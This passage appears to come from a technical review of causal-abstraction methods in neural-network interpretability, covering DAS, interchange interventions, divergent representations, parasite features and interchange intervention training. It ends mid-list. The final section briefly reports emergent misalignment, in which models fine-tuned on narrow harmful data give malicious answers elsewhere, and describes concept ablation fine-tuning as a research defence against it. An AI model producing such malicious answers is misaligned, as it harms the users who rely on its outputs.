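Wu and colleagues also argue in the reply that many algorithms can be correct abstractions of the same network, and they see no reason to dismiss the one that appears in rotated coordinates. There, the copying network computes x − x + x. The halfway direction between h1 and h2 supplies the first x, a perpendicular direction cancels it, and h3 supplies the last. On this view, the halfway direction does carry a copy of the input. If the input is 1 and a swap sets that copy to 5, the other two terms don't change, and the output is 5 − 1 + 1 = 5.

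Makelov and colleagues had considered that reading and conceded that they had no definition of the true explanation, but they still thought the reading implausible for GPT-2. It would require strong signals that cancel almost exactly in every MLP along the path. The rotation that makes the halfway direction look natural would also have to mix numbers from the MLP and the residual stream, even though different components of a transformer seem to do different jobs. The random-weight test supports their view, because if DAS finds the direction whatever the MLP's weights are, finding it is not evidence about what the MLP learned.

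Wu and colleagues also dispute the experiments themselves:

- **The measure of success.** The MLP direction flipped 4.2 per cent of answers in a model that does the task correctly 91.6 per cent of the time. They read this as a failure to find anything. A fall in the score gap can also mean very little: if the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the gap halves and the answer stays the same.
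- **The facts.** Each direction was the product of a single pair of facts, and the test used the same pair. The only algorithm under test was then "return the source's answer", which fits any model that returns an answer. They would train on many facts and test on others.
- **The spread of hidden vectors.** Makelov and colleagues had plotted how far examples differ along the null-space part and along the remainder. Wu and colleagues reply that such differences are correlations and cannot establish what causes the output.

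The objection about the measure is weaker for typical prompts, which start at odds of 33 to 1. A 46.7 per cent fall in the logit difference reduces those odds to about 6 to 1, a substantial change even though the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues also point out that four heads write the name signal and three do most of the reading, so a single component could matter without being able to flip the answer. The objection about facts is sound, and nobody should treat those directions as where GPT-2 XL stores a fact. Makelov and colleagues reached the same conclusion, and their warning applies to anyone who runs DAS on too few examples.

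Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment and obtained nearly the same numbers, with an IIA of 70 per cent in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4 per cent in the MLP. They also traced where the signal arises within layer 8. IIA was about 11 per cent on entry, 48 per cent in the output of the attention heads and 69 per cent at the end of the layer. No head could carry the signal alone, and the two most important heads together had an IIA below 20 per cent.

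Both sides therefore agree that GPT-2 keeps the order of the names in the residual stream and not in this MLP. They disagree about the MLP direction, which Makelov and colleagues consider a false explanation that looks like a true one. Wu and colleagues see it as either a failed search or, if the effect proves robust, a discovery about latent structure. The disagreement narrowed somewhat when Geiger, an author of both DAS and the reply, became a co-author of the conference version of the original paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* In that version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) add that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset, but they still expect it to be widespread.

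Researchers have not settled how often this problem misleads them in practice, but some now design methods to avoid it. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) swaps only within the residual stream and looks for subspaces that depend on one another as little as possible, rather than those with the largest effect on the output. The halfway direction would fail that criterion because its coordinate determines the coordinate that cancels it.

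### States that no input produces

The halfway swap works by giving h2 a value that no input gives it. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Satchel Grant and colleagues study how often interventions create such states, which they call divergent representations.

Swapping coordinates between natural vectors is almost bound to create some vectors that don't occur naturally. Suppose the natural vectors for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the centre, the source is at the rightmost point, (r, 0), and the base is at the top, (0, r). Combining the source's first coordinate with the base's second gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because its distance from the centre is √(r² + r²) = r√2, or about 1.41r.

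Many other swaps stay inside the natural region, but an experimenter who tries every pair will eventually leave it. Among convex regions, the only exception is a box with sides parallel to the axes, in which every value of one coordinate can occur with every value of the others. Rotating the space first, as DAS does, doesn't help with a disc, because rotation doesn't change its shape.

Grant and colleagues then measured the divergence that three common methods produce in language models. The first, mean-difference patching, adds the average difference between two conditions to a hidden vector. They tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in a task about how the model links entities to their attributes. The second, tested on the same model, replaces hidden vectors with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions of them. The third was Boundless DAS, which they tested on the Alpaca price task.

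Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, the average distance the points of one cloud would have to move to match another. For all three methods, the edited vectors were further from natural ones than two sets of natural vectors were from each other. So even methods that control the model's answers well cause divergence. The measurements do not show that any conclusion drawn with these methods is wrong, since a state can be unnatural in ways that make no difference.

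### Harmless and pernicious divergence

The copying network contains examples of both kinds. Swapping h3, the correct direction, gives (1, 0, 5). No input produces this vector, because h1 and h3 are always equal in normal use, but the mismatch is harmless because the output ignores h1. Swapping the halfway direction gives (3, 2, 1), where the unnatural value of h2 is the entire cause of the result. The size of a divergence is a poor guide to whether it does harm, since (3, 2, 1) is slightly closer to its nearest natural vector, at a distance of 2.45, than (1, 0, 5) is, at 2.83.

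Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it lies in the behavioural null space, meaning that adding it to natural vectors doesn't change the result of the later computation. A divergence can also be harmless when later layers use only a variable's sign. If a swap replaces 3 with 1, the combination with the rest of the vector may be new, but both values have the same effect on later layers. Whether a divergence counts as harmless depends on the researcher's claim, because a change that cancels out by the final layer could still mislead someone studying the layers in between.

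Pernicious divergence activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that stays inactive on natural inputs. The paper demonstrates this with a network that receives four numbers and has three hidden units:

u1 = max(0, 0.75h1 + 0.25h2 + 0.5h4 − 0.5)

u2 = max(0, h2 − 0.5)

u3 = max(0, h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)

The network outputs class A if the units add up to more than zero, and class B otherwise. The natural vectors for A are (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates u1, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates u2. Those for B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate none of the units. No natural vector activates u3.

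The mean difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to either B vector changes the answer to A. For the second B vector, the change happens through u1, as it would for a natural member of class A. The first becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which leaves u1 and u2 at zero and sets u3 to 0.5. The same intervention therefore uses a normal pathway for one input and a hidden pathway for the other, and we can't tell the two cases apart from the answers.

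Some damage may not show up in the experiment. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, C, and a number representing the context. After the intervention, the first B vector still gives A when the context value is low, but at 0.9 it gives C, which no natural vector does at that value. They call this a dormant behavioural change. Finding every such case would require testing every possible context.

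Researchers sometimes check that their edited states look normal. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports such a check for Google's Gemma 3. The edited vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals, and their lengths were 0.91 to 1.10 times the original lengths, close to the variation between ordinary prompts. The same interventions at the next token position caused similar drift but had a markedly different effect on the model's stated confidence. This is good evidence that general disruption didn't cause the effect, but weaker evidence that a dormant pathway didn't. *Whose Effect Is It?* observes that a swap within a learned subspace never moves a vector further than the distance between base and source, yet can still activate a dormant pathway.

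### Training swaps to stay close to natural states

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a second goal to the search, the counterfactual latent (CL) loss, which Grant had introduced in earlier work. It compares each edited vector with natural vectors that have the values the swap was supposed to produce. In the addition example, setting S to 9 in a run on (1, 2, 3) should produce a state with S = 9 and c = 3. The inputs (4, 5, 3) and (2, 7, 3) produce such states naturally. The average of their hidden vectors becomes the target t for the edited vector e:

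CL loss = ½‖e − t‖² − ½cos(e, t)

The first term penalises distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. The search minimises the ordinary DAS loss plus ε times the CL loss, so a larger ε puts more weight on closeness to the target.

On the Alpaca price task, small values of ε reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering IIA. The method required generating a new prompt for every swap, because the dataset rarely contained one with exactly the right combination of values.

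They also tried a version of the CL loss that compares only the parts of the vectors within the subspaces for the algorithm's variables. They tested it on artificial hidden vectors with two meaningful dimensions, 16 dimensions of noise and ten classes. They trained with the CL loss instead of the DAS loss, so they used the network's answers only to score the result. The earth mover's distance along the meaningful dimensions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA was 99.7 per cent with the DAS loss and 99.9 per cent with the CL loss.

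The CL loss also did better when the researchers trained a subspace on one group of classes and tested it on another. Across 30 training runs, divergence during training accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in IIA on the new classes. But the runs used three different combinations of losses, so the correlation does not show that divergence itself caused the failures.

Averages can also be poor targets. In the network with three hidden units, the average of the two natural A vectors is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). This vector sets all three units to zero, so the network classifies it as B. Pulling edited vectors towards an average is safe only if the states around that average behave like the natural ones.

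Grant and colleagues acknowledge that their loss reduces harmless and pernicious divergence alike, and that they have no general way to tell the two apart. They also acknowledge that hidden pathways can remain even when divergence is reduced. They recommend reporting any divergence outside the null space and repeating interventions in varied contexts.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) studies how to detect interventions that succeed for the wrong reason. It adds pathways to real models without changing their normal computation on the benchmark prompts. Because the researchers built these pathways, they know which interventions succeed by activating them and can measure how reliably a proposed detector identifies those interventions.

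## Whether any network can be matched to any algorithm

The disputed subspaces in GPT-2 were all linear, because DAS can only rotate a hidden representation before it swaps some of the coordinates. The definition of causal abstraction allows the alignment map to be any invertible function, and a nonlinear map might find variables that a rotation misses. But Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched to any network that solves it, which makes the test worthless if the map is unrestricted.

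### How a network might store a variable

Choosing a kind of map means assuming something about how networks store information. The privileged bases hypothesis treats individual neurons as the natural units. If it is correct, the map can leave the vector as it is, and the experimenter only has to pick the right neurons.

DAS depends on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network stores each variable in a linear subspace that may lie at any angle to the neurons. The subspace can have several dimensions, so it is debatable whether the circle on which language models arrange the days of the week is a counterexample. Sutter and colleagues list it as evidence of non-linear encoding, while Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, count it as a linear feature with more than one dimension.

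The non-linear representation hypothesis allows a representation to have any shape. Csordás and colleagues found a clear example in small recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time, after training them to repeat sequences. In these networks, a vector's direction identifies a symbol and its length identifies the symbol's position. If a symbol appears twice, both occurrences lie on the same line, so no linear subspace can hold one without the other. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no pretrained large language model in which researchers had found a causal variable stored non-linearly.

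### The theorem

Sutter and colleagues make five assumptions:

1. It is possible to list the inputs one by one, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and of digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different hidden vectors at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some hidden vector that leads to it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
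5. The network solves the task.

They proved that a transformer with random weights almost certainly satisfies the second assumption, if we ignore numerical rounding. The third can fail in a model with a very large vocabulary, where some tokens may never be the most likely prediction, but this seems to be rare.

The three-digit addition example shows how the proof works. On the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6), the algorithm that adds a and b first predicts an output of 12 after the swap. The proof constructs a map that makes this happen in two stages.

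The first stage gives new coordinates to the vectors that real inputs produce, so that each coordinate alone identifies the whole input. For instance, every coordinate could be 123 for the base input and 456 for the source input. The coordinate assigned to S then determines a + b, but only because it identifies the whole input.

The second stage deals with the swaps. Putting the source's value into the S coordinate gives a vector with 456 there and 123 everywhere else. No input has these coordinates, so the map can still send them back to any unused hidden vector. The proof uses one that makes the network output 12, and repeats this step for all 999,000 pairs of different inputs. There are always enough vectors to choose from because of the third assumption and because small changes to a vector rarely change the output.

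Every swap now succeeds, whether or not the network ever computes a + b, because the map has the algorithm's prediction for each pair built into it. One could build another map the same way for the algorithm that adds b and c first. Interchange interventions were meant to tell such algorithms apart, but they can't if the maps are unrestricted.

The fifth assumption matters only when the base and the source are the same input. The swap then changes nothing, so the network must already give the right answer. For all other pairs, the map can supply the right answer itself, which suggests that the map could also score well on a network that fails the task.

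### Maps that fit untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network to test whether such maps can be learned in practice. This kind of network splits a vector into two halves, adds a function of the second half to the first, and then adds a function of the updated first half to the second. Subtraction undoes each step, so the map is invertible however complicated the functions are.

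On the hierarchical equality task, a ten-layer map of this kind scored close to 100 per cent for both comparison hypotheses in all three layers of the network. The third layer no longer showed the sharp drop that had suggested the network combines its comparisons by then. Such maps also scored above 80 per cent on random networks, which have not learned to make these comparisons.

The language model experiments used Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints saved throughout training. The task was again to complete a sentence with the right name. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA (as in Mary, John, John, Mary). The experimenters trained each map on a million swaps in the model's middle layer and assigned half the coordinates to the variable.

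The models tested came in four sizes, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned the task. The non-linear map reached an IIA of 100 per cent on all four sizes when the weights were random. It also fitted the two smaller models after training, somewhat less accurately, even though they could not do the task.

The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at about step 3,000 of training. An eight-layer map scored nearly 100 per cent at every checkpoint, including those before the model began to learn the task. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only as training went on. Rotations came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

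We would expect this result if training gradually leads the model to encode a variable in a linear subspace. Sutter and colleagues admit that it inclines them towards the linear hypothesis, but say they cannot justify this formally. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may perform part of the task itself.

The resulting problem is called the non-linear representation dilemma. A researcher who allows only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores non-linearly, while one who allows any map will find whatever algorithm they look for. Probing had the same difficulty, since a powerful enough probe can learn a property by itself instead of reading it from the network. Researchers proposed several ways to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity, but never agreed on one.

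### Whether the maps work on new inputs

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples or that a learned map will work on new inputs. For the hypothesis that the equality network stores its first object, for example, even the non-linear maps scored about 50 per cent. They exceeded 99 per cent on the training examples when there were only 1,000 swaps, few enough for the reversible network to memorise, but could not get above 55 per cent when there were 1.28 million.

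In the name task, the caveat gives more protection when the test sentences use new names. The maps for untrained models worked on new sentences that used the same names as the training set. But when Sutter and colleagues tested the 410-million-parameter model on entirely new names, they could no longer find a map that worked for the untrained version. For the trained version, the non-linear map was still perfect and the rotation still scored fairly high.

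Even with a flexible map, that comparison separates a model that has learned the task from one that has not, but it does not separate two algorithms that both solve the task. Rotations did much better at this in an experiment where the researchers knew the right algorithm. The input was three pairs of objects, and the answer was true if the middle pair and at least one of the outer pairs matched. One algorithm checks whether the left and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and right pairs both match, and returns true if either check succeeds. The other first checks whether at least one outer pair matches, and returns true if one does and the middle pair also matches.

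Sutter and colleagues trained one network to hold the first algorithm's variables in its second layer, and another to hold the second algorithm's. Rotations scored about 100 per cent for the algorithm each network had learned, but for the other algorithm they scored about 75 per cent in the first network and 65 per cent in the second. Non-linear maps scored close to 100 per cent for both algorithms in both networks. This is good evidence for restricting the map when the variables are stored linearly. However, the training had placed the variables in fixed groups of neurons, so the experiment cannot show how often networks store their variables linearly without being trained to.

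### Several algorithms for one network

Rival explanations can also arise without flexible maps. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues showed in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) that several algorithms can match the same network and that one algorithm can match several subspaces within it.

Some of these cases are harmless, as when one algorithm for the equality task has a variable for each comparison and another has a variable for only the left one. Others are a problem because the algorithms use different steps, such as adding a and b first or adding b and c first. A high IIA for one of these algorithms is weak evidence that the network uses it unless the researcher has also tested the other.

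In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) replace the question with an easier one, whether two networks use the same algorithm, whatever that algorithm is. Their method alters parts of each network that don't affect its behaviour, producing variants that should still use the original network's algorithm. It then checks whether a variant's hidden representations are about as similar to the other network's as to its original network's.

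They tried this on 600 small transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The transformers used six known algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count its elements. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. For the name task, it was 0.73 or higher within the GPT-2 and Pythia families and 0.13 between them, which fits earlier findings that the two families solve the task differently. The method avoids having to name an algorithm, but it still assumes something about how networks store information, because it counts two representations as similar if a linear transformation turns one into the other.

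### What it takes to implement a computation

Philosophers ran into a similar problem decades ago. On a simple account, a physical object carries out a computation if one can pair its successive states with the states of the computation. Hilary Putnam and John Searle objected that this makes it trivial to say that an object carries out a computation, because one can pair the states of almost any object with those of almost any computation. David Chalmers replied that each part of the computation's state needs a counterpart in the object, and that the causal relations among the parts have to match.

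Geiger, Harding and Icard make this reply precise with the equation for causal abstraction. On their account, a network implements an algorithm if one can redescribe the network in new coordinates and then group those coordinates into the algorithm's variables, so that interventions on the network and the algorithm have matching effects. They treat the theorem as a stronger version of the old objection because it holds even though the causal relations match.

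They still allow strange maps. Any map that satisfies the equation lets an experimenter fully control the network in the algorithm's terms, including changing one variable while leaving the others alone. They consider this enough for a minimal sense of "implement", and they ask for more only when the algorithm is supposed to explain what the network does.

Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a circuit for the equality task that stores whether the left pair matches and the final answer, but not whether the right pair matches. Comparing the two stored values gives the missing result, so in suitable coordinates the circuit implements the usual algorithm with both comparisons. To change the left comparison alone, an experimenter would have to set its stored value and also rewire the final answer so that it depends only on the right pair. Many people would say that this circuit doesn't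 really use the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard think this intuition is about what makes a good explanation.

A good explanation, they argue, predicts what a system will do in new situations. Suppose a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair and then comparing the results. The child should then be able to solve it with arrows too, if they can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. An answer sheet for shapes and faces can't predict this because it has no entries for arrows. They make a similar case for linear maps. Later parts of a network can easily read a linear variable, so an algorithm found this way is more likely to reflect how the network handles untested inputs. As evidence, they cite a 2025 experiment by Huang and colleagues, in which variables located with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on altered tasks, such as a price comparison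 in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

They overstate one supporting point when they write that multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the maps guaranteed by the theorem. This is true of the first-object hypothesis, but the reversible networks learned their maps well in most of Sutter and colleagues' experiments. The argument from prediction does not depend on this point, because the failure on new names supports it directly.

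### Stating what the evidence can distinguish

Joshi and colleagues approach the problem through identifiability, which is whether the available evidence is enough to settle a claim. They want researchers to state the quantity they are estimating, the interventions they allow, and the equivalence class, which is the set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well. For example, if sentiment and topic always change together in a dataset, no analysis of that dataset can distinguish a sentiment feature from a topic feature.

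By the theorem, unrestricted maps put every algorithm that solves the task into one equivalence class. Allowing only rotations makes the class smaller. In the equality network, this restriction excludes the first-object algorithm but keeps both comparison algorithms. The conclusion that the network computes the comparisons therefore depends on the assumption that it stores its variables linearly.

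Other assumptions can narrow the class further. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) learn the high-level model from measurements of the system instead of testing one that an expert proposes. They prove that the method recovers the right variables, up to simple relabelling, if each high-level variable has "anchors", which are low-level variables that influence only it and others that only it influences. The proof specifies what a researcher would need to check, but it gives no reason to expect anchors in a trained language model.

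### When a rotation is already too flexible

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026), a follow-up by the four researchers behind the theorem and several new colleagues, weakens the case for relying on linearity alone. It shows that linear maps, and even rotations, can find variables that a network doesn't use. The paper's thought experiment starts with a language model that chooses "is" or "are" by whether the subject is singular or plural. It then adds a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female but has no connection to any later part of the network.

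Suppose the new neuron is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and the model's own coordinate for number is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. A sentence about a man has the coordinates (−2, −1), and one about a woman has (2, −1). If an experimenter replaces the man's value along the direction halfway between the two axes with the woman's, this adds (2, 2) to the man's vector and gives (0, 1). The number coordinate has changed from singular to plural, so the verb becomes "are". The experimenter could conclude that the model uses gender to choose the verb, although the gender neuron has no effect on the model's output.

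This resembles the dormant direction in GPT-2's MLP, except that the model uses the second direction here all the time. A check for unusual activity in unused directions might therefore miss it. Swapping the whole vector would expose it, because a sentence about one woman also takes "is".

Nobody adds such neurons to real models, but these models do contain directions that separate inputs by some property and play no part in the task. The researchers report that DAS found parasite features in pretrained models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. The maps in these experiments were linear but slightly more flexible than rotations. The arithmetic above suggests that this flexibility helps because a rotation changes the verb only if the gender values are large enough compared with the number values, whereas a map that can also stretch the space does not depend on their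 size.

### Which linear results hold up

Negative results from DAS need the most qualification because they concern only linear subspaces. For example, the drop in the third layer of the equality network shows that the comparisons are no longer linearly accessible there, but it does not show that they are gone. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement under interventions does not establish where a network represents each variable, unless the alignment also gives each variable its own block.

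The positive result for the first layer of the equality network is well supported, since the same search failed on small random networks and on the rival first-object hypothesis. In Alpaca, the transfer tests are strong evidence that the search did not just memorize answers. They are weaker evidence against a subspace that combines a direction tracking whether the price is above the lower limit with one pushing the answer towards yes. Such a subspace could also transfer, and it would pass the swaps for the left boundary even if Alpaca did not normally use it. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that Alpaca makes the comparison than that its answer depends on this particular subspace.

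The swaps between tasks in Llama are harder to explain away. When a subspace copied from "6+8=" makes the model answer "February" to a question about months, the model itself has to turn 14 into a month, because neither the rotation nor the addition problem contains that step.

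## Training a network's weights under intervention

DAS leaves a network's weights unchanged and searches for an algorithm that the network may already implement. Researchers can instead choose an algorithm, decide where in the network each variable should go, and train the weights until swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method, called interchange intervention training (IIT).

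### Interchange intervention training, step by step

1. **Fix the alignment map.** The experimenter writes the high-level model and assigns a group of neurons to each variable. The assignment stays the same throughout training.
2. **Swap in both systems.** The experimenter draws a base and a source input and carries out the usual interchange intervention on the algorithm and the network. The algorithm's output becomes the label.
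3. **Update the weights.** Backpropagation traces the error back through the network to find how each weight should change. At the swap it splits and continues through both runs, so the weights below that point receive two updates, one from the base run and one from the source run.

The loss adds up the errors over pairs of training inputs:

L(θ) = Σ Loss(Alg(b, s, V), Net(b, s, N; θ))

- b and s are the base and source inputs.
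- Alg(b, s, V) is the algorithm's output on b when variable V takes its value from s.
- Net(b, s, N; θ) is the network's output on b when the neurons N, which are aligned with V, take their values from s.
- θ stands for the network's weights, which are all that training changes.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with another small network that computes logical AND:

h1 = 0.45 x1 + 0.05 x2

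h2 = 0.05 x1 + 0.50 x2

output = h1 + h2 − 1

A positive output means true, and the network answers all four inputs correctly. The alignment pairs h1 with the first input and h2 with the second. Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0). If the algorithm takes its first variable from the source, it computes 1 AND 1, which is true. In the network, h1 becomes 0.45 and h2 stays at 0.50, so the output is −0.05, which is false. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail in this way, so the IIA is 81.25 per cent.

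A single update on a failed swap raises the two large weights to about 0.50 and 0.55 and the bias from −1 to −0.95, and slightly increases the output weights. The same swap now gives an output of about 0.13, which counts as true. All 32 swaps now succeed, and the network's answers to ordinary inputs haven't changed.

In the earlier AND example, the experimenter kept the weights fixed and rotated the coordinates until the variables lined up. IIT instead keeps the coordinates fixed and trains the weights. It minimises the same kind of error as DAS, but a high IIA after IIT shows only that the training worked, whereas after DAS it is evidence about what the network had already learned.

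If the loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under the chosen alignment. This can also hold when the loss is positive. In the AND network, every answer is right after the update, but the loss is still positive because the probabilities are not yet 0 or 1.

### Vision, instructions and language inference

Geiger and colleagues tested IIT on three tasks whose test sets differ systematically from the training data. Their main baseline was multi-task training, which adds linear classifiers to predict each variable from its assigned neurons and uses their errors to update the network's weights. This makes the information available in those neurons but does not require the rest of the network to use it. A second baseline, data augmentation, makes the swap in the inputs and uses the algorithm to compute the new label.

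In the vision task, the input is a grid of four handwritten digits. The top left digit is a pointer to the answer, with 0 to 3 selecting the top right digit, 4 to 6 the bottom left, and 7 to 9 the bottom right. The training images never had a 1, 2 or 3 in the top right, and the other two answer positions lacked certain digits too. The researchers trained ResNet18, a standard image network, and assigned each digit to the matching quarter of an early layer.

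| Training method | Test accuracy | Test IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Multi-task | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| Data augmentation | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| IIT | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| IIT and multi-task | 96.0% | 96.6% |
| IIT without swaps between positions | 0.1% | 16.9% |

The last row explains most of the result. IIT succeeded only when the experimenters also copied values between positions, for instance from the top left of one image to the top right of another. These swaps supply combinations that the training images lack. Data augmentation supplies them too, by moving the pictures, and it came within three points of IIT. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the value of knowing that the four positions hold the same kind of variable than for the value of intervening on hidden representations.

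In the second task, a network reads a command and a map and must produce the exact sequence of actions that leads to a target object. IIT assigned separate blocks of neurons to the target's size, colour and shape, and to its horizontal and vertical distance. The tests used unseen combinations such as yellow squares and small cylinders, targets to the south-west, and routes of 11 to 13 actions after training on at most 10. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct sequences, averaged over three runs.

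| Training method | New colour | New size | New direction | Longer route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.0 | 41.7 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Multi-task | 76.9 | 39.5 | 0.0 | 9.1 |
| IIT | 74.1 | 65.7 | 0.3 | 10.2 |
| IIT and multi-task | 80.4 | 74.8 | 14.7 | 25.8 |

IIT alone clearly beat multi-task training only on new sizes. Combining the two worked best in every test, but the network still failed on most new directions and longer routes.

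The third task was MQNLI, the inference dataset on which BERT had matched only part of the labelling algorithm in the 2021 experiment. Geiger and colleagues now trained BERT to store one of the algorithm's variables, the relation between the two verb phrases, in the vector above the first sentence's verb. When they chose a vector in layer 6 or later, accuracy and IIA were both close to 100 per cent. Data augmentation gave perfect accuracy but very low IIA. A network can therefore answer every test question correctly without storing the variable in the chosen vector, though it may store it elsewhere.

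IIT's success depends on where in the network each variable is placed. In the vision network, each variable had to sit directly above its own picture, and alignments with later layers did not work. In the navigation task, performance also depended on how the researchers paired the inputs. IIT therefore suits problems for which someone already knows a good algorithm and can find a part of the network able to carry it out.

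### Distilling a large model into a small one

IIT can use another network, instead of a handwritten algorithm, to supply the labels. *Causal Distillation for Language Models* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to distillation, in which a small student model learns to imitate a large teacher. Standard distillation trains the student to match the teacher's output probabilities and some of its hidden representations, but the matched representations may have different effects in the two models.

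Suppose the teacher and the student both read "I ate some" followed by a hidden word, but their middle-layer vectors for the second word are replaced with vectors from a sentence about water. The teacher might then predict "pizza" and the student "salad". The new loss measures the difference between the two predictions, and the student is trained to reduce it. At each step, the experimenters choose one student layer at random and swap 30 per cent of the token vectors. The student serves as the high-level model because it is meant to be a simpler description of the teacher.

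The teacher was the 12-layer BERT, and the students had six or three layers. Each student trained on about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text, with 15 runs for each method. In the six-layer student, the best version lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 15.69 to 13.45. It raised the average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, from 75.8 to 77.1. The share of exact answers on the question-answering benchmark SQuAD rose from 70.2 to about 72 per cent. In the three-layer student, perplexity fell from 29.5 to 24.9 and the GLUE score rose from 67.4 to 69.4.

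Wu and colleagues report that their student keeps 97 per cent of the GLUE score of DistilBERT, the standard distilled model, with 97 per cent less training data. Ordinary distillation accounts for most of this, since it reaches 95 per cent on the same small dataset. It is also unclear how much the causal correspondence contributes. Matching every layer, only the middle one, or only late ones gave GLUE scores between 76.7 and 76.8, so the pairing of layers hardly affected GLUE. It affected perplexity somewhat more, and the fullest alignment did best.

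### Networks with known circuits

IIT can also produce test cases for interpretability tools. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers to implement known circuits, so that researchers can check whether a tool finds the right circuit. For 85 of them, the circuit came from Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights. Tracr's own transformers are poor test cases because most of their weights are zero. The remaining model performs a simplified version of the task of choosing the right name in sentences about Mary and John.

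Plain IIT was not enough, because it never swaps the neurons outside the alignment. For example, a network that should compute 3x + 2 might have one neuron that holds 3x and gives the correct output under every swap. Two other neurons each hold x, and the output adds one and subtracts the other. These two cancel on every ordinary input and also when the experimenter swaps only the first neuron. But replacing the value of just one of them changes the output, so they are part of the computation even though the algorithm has no variable that corresponds to them.

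Strict IIT adds a second kind of swap, which replaces a component outside the circuit with its value from a source input and trains the network to still give the base input's correct answer. Gupta and colleagues trained the networks until both kinds of swap succeeded every time on the validation data, which usually took one to eight hours on a single graphics processor. Components outside the circuit often changed the output in networks trained with plain IIT but had little effect in those trained with strict IIT.

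Gupta and colleagues then ran five circuit-discovery tools on 16 of the models. ACDC, which uses interventions to decide which connections to keep, did better than subnetwork probing, which learns a mask by gradient descent (p ≈ 0.0004). In an earlier comparison, based partly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, the two did about equally well. Edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each connection from gradients, did poorly in its basic form, but a version that averages gradients along a path was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

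The ranking may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues built the networks. Training to a perfect score left very small gradients, which puts gradient-based tools at a disadvantage. Components outside the circuits may also still contribute to the output, since setting them to zero affected it, although replacing them with their averages did not. Each model performs only one small task, so a tool's success on these networks is weak evidence that it will work on a large language model, though a tool that fails on them is unlikely to.

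### Explaining a frozen classifier in words

*CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) uses IIT to train a system that explains the decisions of a frozen classifier. The classifier takes an image and a text and decides, for example, whether a meme is offensive. GPT-2 receives the classifier's hidden vector and writes an explanation. Another module turns GPT-2's outputs back into a vector, which goes into a copy of the classifier's final layers. Training makes this copy agree with the original on ordinary inputs and after swaps of a random 20 per cent of the neurons in each.

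Adding the interchange loss and a penalty for differences between the two sets of weights improved most of the scores for how well the explainer imitates the classifier. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues also offer a proof that the whole explainer is a causal abstraction of the classifier. The proof has limited bearing on the written explanations, because the copy receives GPT-2's scores for every word in its vocabulary, summed over the text. Those scores can carry information that never appears in the chosen words, which are all a reader sees.

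### Removing a direction during fine-tuning

The methods described so far use interventions to specify what a network should compute. Developers can also intervene during ordinary fine-tuning to limit what a model learns from imperfect data. The main concern is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrowly harmful examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, starts giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects.

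Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe the procedure:

1. Fine-tune the model on the data and record how its residual stream vectors differ from the original model's.
2. Split the differences into principal components, or use features from a sparse autoencoder. A person or another model reads the texts that activate each one most strongly, and selects those that represent the unwanted concept.
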